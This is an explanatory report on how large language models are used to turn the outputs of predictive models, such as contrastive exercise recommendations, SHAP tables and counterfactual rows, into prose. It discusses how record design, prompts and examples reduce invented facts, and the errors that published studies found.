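# Using language models to put a predictive model's outputs into words without inventing facts

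## What the language model is asked to do

Predictive models recommend treatments, score loan applicants and rank job candidates, and most output only a label or a number. Explainable AI is the field that tries to work out why a model produced a given output. Its methods mostly yield more numbers, such as weights, scores and ranked lists of features. Since about 2023, researchers have been giving those numbers to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and asking it to write the explanation that readers see. LLMs write fluently from this material, but they also add claims that weren't in it, some useful and some false.

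In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked people to pick one of seven exercises for fictitious characters, and showed some participants a recommendation with reasons. One character, Natalie, is a 62-year-old retiree who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. She does little physical activity and enjoys group and indoor activities. The system recommended pilates for her over resistance training, which it presented as many people's choice. GPT-4 wrote the reasons from a prompt with slots for the two exercises and for the advantages of each over the other. The left column shows what those slots probably contained for Natalie, inferred from the finished text.

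| Record | Finished text |
|---|---|
| Chosen option: pilates. Contrast option: resistance training | Recommends pilates and compares it with resistance training |
| Resistance training scores higher on: goal, muscle building | Grants that resistance training may build muscle better |
| Pilates scores higher on: goal, flexibility | Pilates is "more beneficial in terms of elevating overall flexibility" |
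| Natalie's description | Pilates suits Natalie, who wants both muscle and flexibility |
| (no entry) | Pilates works by "elongating, toning muscles and increasing muscle elasticity" |

The claim about elasticity has nothing on its left. GPT-4 supplied it, and the prompt had asked for something of the sort.

### Who does what

The system chose pilates for Natalie with a scoring function, not with GPT-4. The function rates each exercise for her on intensity, goals and preferences, using weights that the researchers fitted to a kinesiology expert's rankings. A second set of weights, fitted to laypeople's answers, predicts what a person would probably have picked. A contrast step then subtracts one exercise's weighted scores from the other's and keeps the concepts on which they differ. GPT-4 comes last, in what Buçinca and colleagues call the presentation module (here, the presentation layer).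 It is asked to turn the resulting record into prose and to add small pieces of common knowledge that the record lacks.

The language model receives a recommendation that has already been chosen, so its mistakes can't change the recommendation. But it generates a justification for whatever option it receives. Buçinca and colleagues built their simulated recommender to be right on 71.4% of tasks. On the rest, GPT-4 received a suboptimal exercise as the chosen option and still generated a justification for it.

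Many systems don't divide the work this way. Buçinca and colleagues note that some recommenders use one LLM both to pick an item and to explain the pick. The explanation then comes from the same system that made the choice, and there is no separately computed account to check it against.

In a halfway arrangement, a separate model makes the decision, but the language model has to guess the reasons for it. *Tell Me a Story!* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) calls the result an "LLMstory". The language model receives the input, the prediction and a description of the features. For an "XAIstory", it also receives a computed explanation of the prediction. The guess in an LLMstory may be a good justification in the sense used in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of the social science of explanation. A justification in this sense explains why a decision is a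 good one and need not describe how it came about. Readers who want to know what the predictive model did need the computed explanation.

### Two kinds of record

Natalie's record contains a contrastive explanation, which is an answer to a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?". The philosopher Peter Lipton, whose 1990 essay *Contrastive Explanation* is a standard reference, called P the fact and Q the foil. "Chosen option" and "contrast option" are safer names here, since the "fact" may be a bad recommendation.

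The answer depends heavily on Q. In Miller's example, a woman opens a door because she is hot. Being hot explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since it would be a reason to do either. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about a hiring decision. The candidate's application is one cause of the hiring, but it doesn't explain why the firm hired her rather than not, since she would have applied either way. Nor does her degree explain why the firm hired her rather than a rival with the same degree.

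A contrast option shortens the explanation. Without one, GPT-4's text for Natalie covered intensity, goal and preference. When the contrast was resistance training, GPT-4 wrote a single bullet point, on flexibility. Miller reports that most authors in the area think all why-questions are contrastive, though the alternative is often left unstated. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom he cites, disagree because they think some questions come from plain curiosity about a fact and call for the whole causal chain.

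A contrastive record compares two outcomes for the same input. It is easy to confuse with a counterfactual record, which describes a small change to the input that would change the output. When only two outcomes exist, the difference between them mostly disappears. Martens and colleagues use counterfactual records when they tell GPT-4 which part of an image, once blurred, makes the classifier switch its answer.

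The other main kind of record is a table of SHAP values, a measure that Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The idea comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. To value one feature, one compares the model's output with and without it, repeats this for every combination of the other features, and takes a weighted average of the differences. The results add up to the prediction:

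f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

In this equation, f(x) is the prediction for the case, φ₀ is a base level that belongs to no feature, and each remaining φ is the SHAP value of one feature. A positive value means the feature pushed the output up, and a negative value means it pushed the output down. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the property expressed by the equation by its usual name, local accuracy. It also cautions that the values depend on how "without a feature" is defined, because a model usually can't run with a feature missing.

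Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, give an example of such a table as an LLM receives it. Their predictive model gives a football team a 55% probability of having the "Man of the Match". Each row holds a feature's name, its SHAP value, the team's own figure, the average in the training data and a short description. Goals have a SHAP value of 0.134, with 2 scored against an average of 1.3, so the two goals raised the predicted probability by about 13 percentage points. Attempts on goal have a SHAP value of −0.051, with 8 against an average of 12.3, so the low number of attempts reduced it by about 5 points. The table holds only the four features with the largest absolute SHAP values, so its values may no longer add up to the prediction.

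A table like this does not yet explain the prediction. Miller argues that presenting someone with causes is causal attribution, which leaves the reader to do the explaining. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) divides the texts that people make from such tables into descriptions and narratives, and words one credit-scoring record both ways. The description is a list: credit amount €3,632, contribution +0.13; age 22, contribution −0.12; and so on through renting, the car loan and the applicant's sex. It doesn't mention that a plus sign means "towards bad risk". The narrative makes the direction clear. The loan amount counts against the applicant, her age is "the strongest counterweight", and the smaller features tip the result to good risk.

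For Cedro and Martens, a narrative has a continuous structure, links of cause and effect, fluent language and a varied vocabulary. Here the word means a connected prose explanation that a language model writes from a record. Cedro and Martens's example also shows that connected prose can imply a sequence that isn't in the data. In the narrative, the model "starts by looking at" the loan amount, and age then pulls the assessment back. A SHAP table has no such order of events, because its values come from averaging over combinations of features.

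### Three kinds of statement

These explanations contain three kinds of statement, and each needs its own kind of check. A model statement describes what drove the prediction. A case statement describes the person or item the prediction is about. A background statement describes something about the world that isn't in the record.

| Kind | In Natalie's explanation | In the football narrative | What to check it against |
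|---|---|---|---|
| Model statement | Pilates beats resistance training on flexibility | Two goals raised the predicted probability | The differing concepts or SHAP values in the record |
| Case statement | Natalie wants muscle and flexibility | The team made 8 attempts | The data on the person or item |
| Background statement | Pilates increases muscle elasticity | Scoring goals is a key factor in a team's performance | A textbook, a database or an expert |

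This sorting is original to this report. The most similar published scheme, by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, separates faithfulness, which is whether the narrative gives each feature the right rank, direction and value, from assumptions, which are general knowledge that the table cannot confirm. In their example, a narrative attributes a team's lower chances to its many fouls, on the grounds that people don't generally appreciate aggressive play in football. The table can confirm the part about fouls, but the claim about what people appreciate is an assumption.

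Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues count feature values under faithfulness. It is still useful to separate case statements from model statements, because the person concerned can often catch errors in case statements. Natalie would notice straight away if the text described her as preferring outdoor exercise. She could not tell that flexibility had carried no weight in the recommendation, because nothing she knows about herself bears on it. Someone has to check model statements against the record for her. A match shows that the text is faithful to the record, but not that the record is true to the predictive model.

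Some statements about the predictive model are wrong regardless of the values in the table. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines narratives about predictive models whose training data left out protected attributes such as sex or ethnicity. Because the model never received these attributes, they have no SHAP values. If a narrative presents one as an input that drove the prediction, the LLM invented that claim.

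One sentence often contains all three kinds of statement, so a checker has to work clause by clause. Whether a statement counts as background also depends on what the record contains. For example, GPT-4's text without a contrast option claims that pilates usually takes place in a group. GPT-4 had received the name of the exercise, Natalie's description and a list of what the expert considers, so this claim was background for the presentation layer. But Buçinca and colleagues had labelled every exercise as group or individual when they built the scoring function. If they had put that label in the record, a few lines of code could have checked the claim.

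Research on text generation already has two terms that cover much of this. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if it can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. In one example, a program writes a basketball report from a table of results that gives Houston 18 wins and 5 losses. Writing "18-4" is an intrinsic hallucination. Writing that Houston has won two straight games is an extrinsic one, because the table has no column for recent form.

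Case statements that contradict the data and model statements with the wrong sign are intrinsic hallucinations. Background statements are extrinsic by definition, whether or not they are true. Ji and colleagues note that extrinsic content may be correct and may help the reader, but they also report that tolerance for hallucination in data-to-text work is very low. A presentation layer can't simply adopt that standard. Buçinca and colleagues describe a character who wants to lose weight, with a record in which running beats pilates on cardio. To follow the explanation, a reader has to know that cardio helps with weight loss, that running is cardio and that pilates isn't, none of which is in the record. If the language model could state only what the record confirms, it could mention cardio but not explain why it matters.

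Background statements therefore need a test of factuality, which Ji and colleagues define as agreement with world knowledge and keep separate from faithfulness to the source. The use of "extrinsic" has varied since their survey. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps the older sense, while *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses the word for output without grounding in the model's training data. From here on, this report uses the plainer term "invented fact" for any statement that contradicts the record or the case, and for any false background statement. The term does not include true background statements, even if nobody supplied them.

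### From templates to prompts

Early systems put explanations into words with hand-written templates, which were fixed sentences with gaps for the features, usually in order of importance. Cedro and Martens say templates give control but produce stiff, unnatural text. Researchers then fine-tuned smaller language models such as T5 and BART to summarise the output of an explanation method. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues describe those texts as strict summaries, free of outside assumptions. In 2023 Martens and colleagues used GPT-4 without fine-tuning. They gave it a description of the dataset, an account of how SHAP works and the table of SHAP values, and asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) lists similar systems that followed, including Explingo, ContextualSHAP, GraphXAIN for graph models and XForecast for time series. Some newer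 prompts explicitly ask for outside knowledge. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues instruct the language model to suggest briefly why a feature could have had its effect. Buçinca and colleagues have it name the main characteristic of the better exercise and connect that to a benefit for the character, which is why Natalie's explanation mentions muscle elasticity.

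## Choosing what the predictive model hands over

The predictive model that chose pilates for Natalie works with energy figures, encoded goals and a set of weights. GPT-4 received only her description, the names of two exercises and two short lists of concepts. The language model has to omit or guess anything the builder leaves out of this record, so the record's design affects which invented facts can appear later.

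### How a score becomes two lists of concepts

Buçinca and colleagues describe people and exercises in the same six terms: intensity, three possible goals (cardiovascular fitness, muscle and flexibility), indoor or outdoor setting, and group or individual practice. For an exercise, intensity is its energy demand in METs, where one MET is roughly what a body uses at rest. For a person, it is the effort they can sustain, estimated by an equation from their age, sex, body mass index and activity level.

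A function g(x, y) then combines a person x and an exercise y into seven numbers that measure how well the two fit.

| Part of g(x, y) | Entries | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 2 | One entry is negative if the exercise is too hard for the person, the other if it is too easy; otherwise 0 |
| Goals | 3 | +1 if the exercise serves a goal the person stated, −1 if it doesn't, 0 if the person didn't state that goal |
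| Preferences | 2 | 1 if the exercise matches the preference, 0 if it doesn't |

The values for goals rely on encoding each goal as zero or one. Missing a stated goal lowers the score by one point, but missing a preference leaves it unchanged.

The score of an exercise is a weighted sum of these entries:

f = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₇g₇

Experts can pick the exercises they would prescribe, though few could write down seven such weights. A kinesiology expert picked exercises for 12 fictitious characters from a list of 15. For each character, she chose a best set, typically two or three similar exercises such as pilates and yoga, and then a second-best set. Each exercise in the best set ranks above every exercise outside it, and each exercise in the second-best set ranks above every exercise in neither set. These rankings gave 322 pairwise comparisons.

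Buçinca and colleagues learned the weights from comparisons by subtracting the loser's seven numbers from the winner's. If the weights are right, the weighted sum of these differences is positive. They fitted a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, to the differences and used its coefficients as the weights. When they left one character out of the training data at a time, the classifier agreed with the expert on an average of 86% of that character's pairs.

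The contrast step reuses the same weights. It multiplies each entry of g by its weight, once for the chosen option and once for the contrast option, and subtracts:

Δ = w ∘ g(x, chosen option) − w ∘ g(x, contrast option)

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so Δ contains seven differences. Concepts with a positive difference go into the list that favours the chosen option, and those with a negative difference go into the list that favours the contrast option.

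Natalie wants both muscle and flexibility. To show the computation for her with invented numbers, suppose pilates counts as 1 for flexibility and 0 for muscle, and resistance training is the reverse. Suppose also that the weights are 1.0 for muscle and 1.5 for flexibility, and that the two exercises are equal on everything else.

| Concept | Weight | Pilates: g, weighted | Resistance training: g, weighted | Difference |
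|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 1.0 | −1, −1.0 | +1, +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Flexibility | 1.5 | +1, +1.5 | −1, −1.5 | +3.0 |
| Sum | | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |

Pilates wins by 1. The list in its favour contains flexibility, and the list in favour of resistance training contains muscle.

These lists keep the direction of each difference but drop its size. If the weight on flexibility were 1.01, pilates would win by only 0.02, and GPT-4 would receive the same record. In the actual text, GPT-4 called pilates "ideally suited" to Natalie. The two lists can't support or refute a claim that strong. A builder who wants the text to distinguish a narrow win from a clear one has to give the language model the sizes too, or at least a label such as "slightly better".

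The formula can also include small differences. Two exercises with different METs always differ in at least one intensity entry, so the formula as written will normally put intensity in one of the lists, even when the gap is a tenth of a MET. A minimum size for inclusion would keep such differences out of the text.

The method depends on the score being a plain sum with a separate term for each concept, so the differences in Δ add up exactly to the gap between the two options. Most predictive models' scores can't be divided exactly like this. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that other systems could compute the contrast from pixel gradients or from concept activations, which are estimates of how strongly a human-readable concept is represented inside a neural network. Those would be approximations, and their errors would carry over into the record.

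Even in the exercise study, the record did not always describe the model that made the choice. On 4 of the 14 tasks with AI support, the researchers deliberately made the recommender err by using the laypeople's weights to pick the exercise. The contrast step, as they describe it, always uses the expert's weights, so on those four tasks GPT-4 received an account of why the expert's scoring function, which had not made the recommendation, would prefer one exercise to another.

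### Which alternative to compare with

Muscle is in Natalie's record only because the contrast option is resistance training. If the contrast option were jogging, and jogging counted as 0 for both muscle and flexibility, Pilates and jogging would both score −1 on muscle. The entries would cancel, and muscle would drop out of the record. Flexibility would remain, with the same difference of +3.

Jacovi and colleagues measured an effect of this kind in a real classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Such classifiers tend to answer "follows" when the two sentences share words. The researchers removed the information about shared words from the classifier's internal representation and measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much this reduced its preference for "follows" over each alternative. The reduction was 0.433 relative to "neither"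 and 0.006 relative to "contradicts". Word overlap is therefore a major reason the classifier chooses "follows" over "neither", but almost no reason it chooses "follows" over "contradicts".

One can also reverse this measurement by fixing the alternative and ranking the factors by how much each favours the chosen option over it. This is closer to what most readers of a recommendation need, because they want to know why they didn't get the option they had in mind. The system has to find out or guess which option that is.

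Buçinca and colleagues chose to guess what a person would pick without help. They had 20 online participants each pick exercises for five characters, unaided. Each of the 100 choices counted as preferred to six other exercises, which gave 600 comparisons, and the researchers fitted a second set of weights to these. This "human model" got 69% of held-out comparisons right, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers expected a modest result because participants disagreed a lot about some characters.

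The human model's top pick was also better than what most people chose. It matched the expert model's top pick for 60% of 50 new characters, while individual participants were right about 30% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to the wisdom of the crowd, in which averaging cancels out individual mistakes. When the human model's top pick is the same as the recommendation, there is nothing to contrast, so the system uses the human model's second pick. The contrast option is therefore the wrong answer that the human model ranks highest. If the characters in the experiment resembled those 50, it was often the exercise ranked second, but the interface still introduced it as something "many people" would choose.

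A simpler method is to use the predictive model's own runner-up as the contrast option, which requires no data on people and no second model. In a comparison over 1,000 characters, the human model supplied that same exercise in about 63% of cases, so using it changed the record in a little over a third of them. It is unclear whether those changes were improvements, because the experiment did not test the runner-up as the contrast option. Participants learned somewhat less from a randomly chosen exercise than from the human model's choice, but the difference was only marginally significant.

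Where a field has official guidelines, the guideline's recommendation is an obvious candidate for the contrast option. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians wanted decision-support tools to compare their suggestions with the existing standard of care. Doctors are familiar with the recommendation and can look up its written rationale, but it is a weaker guide to what a particular doctor was thinking.

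The only sure way to learn what a person would choose is to ask. In one condition of the exercise study, participants answered first, and the system then explained why its recommendation was better than their answer. This ensured that the explanation addressed each participant's actual choice, but people liked the experience less and had to decide before getting any help. When someone's answer agreed with the recommendation, the system gave an explanation without a contrast. For people who use a system repeatedly, Buçinca and colleagues propose, but haven't built, a personal model trained on each user's past choices, which might predict the user's choice more accurately without asking every time.

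For a first version, it seems reasonable to compare against the runner-up by default, or against the guideline where one exists. A human model is worth adding only if it helps enough to justify the extra work, and with 69% accuracy on pairs, it could still often lead to comparisons with options the reader never considered.

### What each column of a SHAP table is for

Many predictive models output one score rather than choosing between options, and the usual record is then a table of SHAP values. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues give the language model a version with five columns, each of which supplies information it would otherwise have to make up.

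| Column | Football example | What the language model can write from it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature name | Attempts | Which input the sentence is about |
| SHAP value | −0.051 | Attempts lowered the predicted probability, by about 5 points |
| Feature value | 8 | The team made 8 attempts |
| Average in the training data | 12.3 | 8 is a low number |
| Description | A short definition | What counts as an attempt |

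The average is the easiest column to forget. An earlier table, from Martens and colleagues, had only each feature's value and SHAP value. A language model that calls 8 attempts "low" from that table is relying on what it has picked up about football. It may well be right, but it will be less reliable with a feature such as the number of existing credits at a bank. The text should also reflect that the average describes the training data. "Below average" means below average for those teams or applicants, who may not resemble the people a reader would compare themselves with.

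The SHAP column needs a sign convention. In a two-class classifier, anything that raises the probability of one class lowers that of the other by the same amount, so a feature's SHAP value is positive for one class and negative for the other. Without a convention, a narrative could get every direction backwards and still look consistent. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues provide only the values for class 1 and instruct the language model to describe every contribution relative to that class.

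The next decision is how many rows to include. SHAP gives every feature a share of the prediction, and a narrative that covered all of the 25 to 40 or so features in the datasets Martens and colleagues used would be unreadable. Martens and colleagues gave GPT-4 the whole table and told it to use only the largest absolute values. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also tried a full table, but for brevity they settled on the four-row table, which code had already sorted and cut. The shorter table also seems safer, because the language model can't misreport rows it doesn't receive and code is better suited to sorting numbers.

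Passing on only the top features can also mislead. Suppose a model has 24 features. The top four have SHAP values of +0.07, +0.05, +0.05 and +0.03, which add up to +0.20. The other twenty are −0.01 each, which add up to −0.20. The prediction then equals the base level, so the score is not unusual. But a table with only the top four rows lists four reasons for a high score and none against it. A language model that receives it will probably write a confident explanation of why the score is high.

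Two extra rows would prevent this, one with the base level and one with the sum of all the features below the cut. The language model could then report that many small factors had the opposite effect, without naming them. A builder may also remove a row on purpose, for instance because it holds a protected attribute such as sex, though that causes other problems.

No column in the table shows what would have happened if the case had been different. A SHAP value compares the prediction made with a feature to predictions made without it. It doesn't show what the model would predict for 9 attempts, or 15, and those predictions can differ in ways that no one would guess from a single case. Most people who read that 8 attempts lowered the team's chances will conclude that more attempts would have raised them, which may be true but isn't established by the SHAP value.

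### Records of what would have to change

A counterfactual record answers that question directly by pairing the original input with a slightly altered one that gets a different prediction. *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) defines the altered input as the x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) while f(x′) ≠ f(x).

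The simplest such record is the single sentence that Martens and colleagues give GPT-4 about a blurred image. It names the blurred part and the predicted class before and after blurring. They also supply a written description of the image, since GPT-4 doesn't receive the picture. They blur one part at a time, so it is clear which blurred part changed the class.

Tables of personal data are harder, because an altered row often differs from the original in several places. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (Fredes and Vitrià, 2024) gives an example with a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The classifier predicts that a married 41-year-old man with a school education, who works 30 hours a week in a blue-collar job, earns less. A search program generated five altered versions of his row for which the classifier predicts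 more than $50,000. GPT-4o received the original and the altered rows, listed the main reasons for the difference, and then wrote a short program to count how many of the altered rows contained each change. Three of the five had a higher level of education, and divorce, a professional job and self-employment each appeared in one.

Divorce and the professional job appeared in the same row, and neither change occurred without the other. GPT-4o nevertheless wrote that divorce led to a higher income with "the same occupation", and that a professional job did so with the same marital status. Both statements contradict the record, and the first reached the final explanation. The count couldn't catch the mistake because it only checked whether each change was present in some row.

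Other parts of the text also did not match the altered rows. One row changed the man's sex to female, but none of GPT-4o's five reasons mentions this. According to the explanation, working more hours can help, but the altered rows that changed his hours all reduced them, to 16 and 19.

A better record would have prevented the error about divorce. If a row contains two changes, code can apply each one separately and run both versions through the predictive model. This might show that the professional job alone is enough to change the prediction, or that the prediction changes only when both are applied. Code can then add the result to the record, so the language model's explanation doesn't depend on a guess.

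The same gap appears in Giorgi and colleagues' work. Their record contains one original row, one altered row and a description of the dataset. The prompt asks for the influence of each changed feature and for interactions between these features, but the two rows contain neither. In their worked example, the altered row has a different occupation, marital status and race. One draft overstated the role of race, another speculated that race had no direct effect, and a third cited age, which hadn't changed. A second language model merged the drafts. It removed the claim about age, which it could check by comparing the rows. It also named occupation as the main driver and added that marriage brings financial stability, but the rows contain no evidence for either claim.

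With three changed features, there are only six partial combinations to test. If the alteration is the smallest possible, none of them will change the prediction, because a partial change that did would be closer to the original. Every change, including the one to race, is then necessary, and no feature should be called the main driver. But search programs don't guarantee the smallest alteration, so someone has to test the combinations.

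Fredes and Vitrià tested how many altered rows the record should hold by comparing one, three and five over 100 cases. They gave GPT-4o only the finished explanation, asked it to construct a new altered row, and checked whether that row changed the predictive model's output as intended.

| Prompt | 1 altered row | 3 altered rows | 5 altered rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an example explanation | 86% | 84% | 93% |
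| With an example explanation | 75% | 73% | 79% |

Five rows did best, but three did slightly worse than one, so adding rows doesn't always help. The test is also lenient. In the worked example, GPT-4o's new row changed education, type of employment and occupation all at once, and that many improvements may well lead to a better prediction even if half the explanation is wrong.

More rows show a reader more ways to reach a different outcome. GPT-4o's prompt also treated a change that appears in more rows as more important, but the search program looks for diverse rows from a random starting point and can return a different set each time, so the ranking may change between runs. Fredes and Vitrià caution that even a change found in every row isn't necessarily essential.

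The builder also decides which features may change. The search program can hold some fixed, so that nobody is advised to change their race. In these experiments every feature was free to vary, and GPT-4o told the man about the income of divorced people while adding that divorce was "not a practical recommendation". Fixing marital status and sex before the search would have kept such changes out of the explanation. If the explanation is meant to expose discrimination, however, the builder would want to leave sex and race free, because readers should know if changing either one changes the prediction.

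When the predictive model works on graphs, we also have to decide how to put them into text. *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models* (Giorgi, Campagnano and colleagues, 2024) explains models that classify a node in a network partly by its neighbours. The counterfactual is an altered graph, which may lack some links or give the node different features. The record describes both graphs by listing each node's connections, so the language model must find the difference between two long descriptions. Code could compute that difference and hand over only the deleted links, much as the contrast step does for Natalie's exercises.

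### When features work together

Neither SHAP values nor altered rows show directly how two features combine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one feature alone adds 0.2 to a prediction, another alone adds 0.1, and the two together add 0.5. The extra 0.2 is their interaction. SHAP divides it equally, so the table lists 0.3 for the first feature and 0.2 for the second. The total is correct, but a language model that reads the rows separately will describe two independent effects, even though 0.2 of the 0.5 depended on the features occurring together.

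Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks*, add the interactions between features to the record. Their predictive model estimates the error rate of a proposed route through an optical network from 12 features, such as path length and the number of fibre spans. These form 66 pairs, too many for a short text. Rezaei and colleagues therefore prompt the language model to give the two or three most important features, and to consult the interaction values only if a feature's effect contradicts what an engineer would expect.

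Two experts rated explanations of 40 predictions without knowing which prompt had produced them. The baseline prompt supplied only SHAP values.

| Rating | SHAP values only | With interactions and a structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Covers the most important points | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| Usefulness (0 to 5) | 3.77 | 4.38 |

Two experts each rated 40 cases, making 80 ratings per prompt, so the difference in correctness is a single rating. Richer records did not make the text noticeably more accurate here, because there was little left to improve. The gains in coverage and usefulness are larger, but the new prompt added detailed instructions and an explanation of the signs as well as the interaction values. To isolate the effect of the interaction values, one would have to run the structured prompt without them.

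The choice of language model may have mattered more. Rezaei and colleagues report that an earlier system for the same kind of task, built on ChatGPT 3.5, reached 65% correctness. Their own baseline also relied on SHAP values alone but scored about 31 points higher using DeepSeek-R1, a newer model trained to reason before it answers. The studies aren't a controlled comparison, and the prompts differed, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the record.

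The rule for when to use the interactions works only if the language model detects something odd, which requires background knowledge about optical networks. When two features interact strongly but each effect looks normal on its own, the rule never applies, and the text describes them as separate causes. Code could instead pick out the largest interaction values, as it does with SHAP values, and add one or two to the record whether or not they are surprising.

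## Instructing the language model to stay within the record

Buçinca and colleagues publish the full prompt they wrote around the record. The instructions are the same for every character, and only the contents of the slots change.

### A contrastive prompt, clause by clause

The table below follows that prompt roughly from top to bottom. The purposes in the middle column are mostly inferred from the wording.

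| Clause | Invention it should prevent | Invention it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The character's description | Made-up goals, age or preferences | Unsupported conclusions about the character, such as weak joints |
| A list of what the expert considers: intensity, goal, preference | Other reasons, such as cost or risk of injury | Wrong claims about an exercise's intensity or goals |
| The concepts on which each exercise is better | Advantages credited to the wrong exercise | Claims about the size of an advantage |
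| Bullet points only for concepts that favour the chosen option | Extra arguments for the recommendation | Extra arguments inside a permitted bullet |
| No mention of the expert | Appeals to authority | Reasons stated as plain fact, with no source |
| An opening sentence that grants the contrast option's advantages | Text that hides the trade-off | Praise for a contrast option with no advantages |
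| Two steps per bullet: a characteristic of the exercise, then a benefit for the character | Background knowledge on other topics | False claims about the characteristic or the benefit |
| Output as JSON, a format that programs can read, with a named entry per concept | Claims that belong to no concept | Anything inside an entry |

The third row probably does the most to prevent invented facts, because GPT-4 is given the two lists and doesn't have to work out which exercise is better for flexibility. Buçinca and colleagues argue that the exercises and concepts leave the language model "little room" to hallucinate. That is plausible for model statements, because the lists allow only a few of them, but less convincing for background statements, because the two-step instruction requires some in every bullet.

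In Natalie's text, GPT-4 followed the rule about bullets but still argued for pilates on muscle, where pilates loses. Inside the single permitted bullet, on flexibility, it also credited pilates with "toning muscles" and called it ideal for someone who wants to build muscle as well. A stricter second step could have prevented this, for instance by allowing only benefits that relate to the concept in the bullet's heading.

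If the contrast option has no advantages to concede in the opening, the prompt instructs GPT-4 to describe it as "also a good choice", which nothing in the record supports. In one condition of the experiment, the contrast option was a random exercise, so this instruction could have led GPT-4 to praise boxing as an exercise for someone frail. It would be safer to omit the concession when the contrast option has no advantages.

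The list in favour of the chosen option could also be empty. Buçinca and colleagues say this can't happen by definition, which is true as long as the chosen option scores higher than the contrast option under the expert's weights. On the four tasks where they made the recommender err, it need not score higher. GPT-4 would then have to justify an exercise with no concept in its favour, and would probably make one up. Code can check for an empty list before the language model runs.

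The JSON format makes one of the other rules enforceable, because a program can compare the name of each entry with the list of permitted concepts and reject any extras. The format doesn't ensure that the sentences are true.

### The prompt for a SHAP table

The prompt that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues use for SHAP tables has seven parts, in this order: the goal of the explanation, a summary of how SHAP works, a description of the dataset and prediction task, the table, a short string with the predicted probability, rules on format, and rules on content.

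The two main content rules require the language model to make each feature's rank and direction clear to the reader and to suggest briefly why the feature could have had that effect. The format rules call for a coherent story of about ten sentences on the four most important features, without tables or lists. He and Martens (2026), who adapted this prompt in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, say the narrative should begin with the prediction and end with a summary.

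That leaves about eight sentences for four features, or two each. One sentence is usually enough to report a feature's value and direction, so the second will tend to contain background knowledge. A limit of six sentences might reduce background statements even without a rule against them.

Both prompts call for background knowledge, but the SHAP prompt also requires a reason for the effect of every feature in the table, even when no sensible reason exists.

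To test whether the detailed rules help, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compared this long prompt with a short one that contained the same data and only brief instructions. They generated 60 narratives with each prompt on each of four language models. Another language model extracted the rank, direction and value of each feature from the narratives, and code compared these with the table. The figures below are averages over the four language models.

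| Agreement with the table | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the feature | 73% | 88% |
| Direction of its effect | 87% | 98% |
| Value of the feature | 96% | 98% |

The share of wrong directions fell from about one in eight to one in forty. The accuracy of the values hardly changed, and for one language model it was very slightly worse with the long prompt. Language models seem to copy numbers well without much instruction.

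Some of the improvement is in clarity rather than truth, because the comparison can count an error when a text doesn't make a feature's rank or direction clear, and the short prompt gave the language model less reason to mention either. Swapping two neighbouring features also counts as two rank errors. The long prompt added all the rules at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. It also doesn't cover background statements.

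The long prompt doesn't rule out errors either. He and Martens show a narrative about a student, written with their version of the prompt, that contradicts the record in three ways. The language model wrote that the student's score for going out was 5 when the table had 4. It also reversed the direction of weekend drinking's effect and swapped the ranks of going out and past failures.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found a more systematic failure when they reversed the order of the four features in the tables and flipped the sign of every SHAP value, so that a table might show goals lowering a football team's chances. They kept the instructions the same. The four language models got at most 4% of the directions wrong with the genuine tables, but 15% to 31% wrong with the altered ones, where they wrote the more sensible original direction instead. In the student data, this happened most often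 with the number of classes a student had previously failed, where it is hard to think of a reason why more failures would help.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspect that the demand for an explanation causes this. If so, the two content rules conflict because the language model can't both report that goals hurt the team and give a plausible reason for it, so it sometimes changes the direction to fit the reason. A builder could tell the language model to always report the direction in the table, and to give no reason if it can't find a good one. This would be easy to test with the same flipped tables.

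An unexpected direction is often what a reader most needs to know about, because it may reveal a fault in the predictive model that the reader would miss if the language model changed the direction to the expected one without saying so.

### Showing the language model examples

A builder can show the language model a few finished explanations instead of adding rules. Zytek, Pido and colleagues tested this in *Explingo* (2024) with a GPT-4o component called the Narrator. Its basic prompt is much shorter than the two above, with two sentences of instructions, a note on what the predictive model predicts, and the top features with their values and SHAP values.

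Without examples in its prompt, GPT-4o wrote that a house's living area increased the price "by 16382.07 units". Zytek and colleagues wanted something closer to "about $16,000". They tried three versions of the instructions, including one that asked for natural language and one that asked for every value, but neither addition improved the overall score. So they added one to five hand-written narratives to the prompt as examples.

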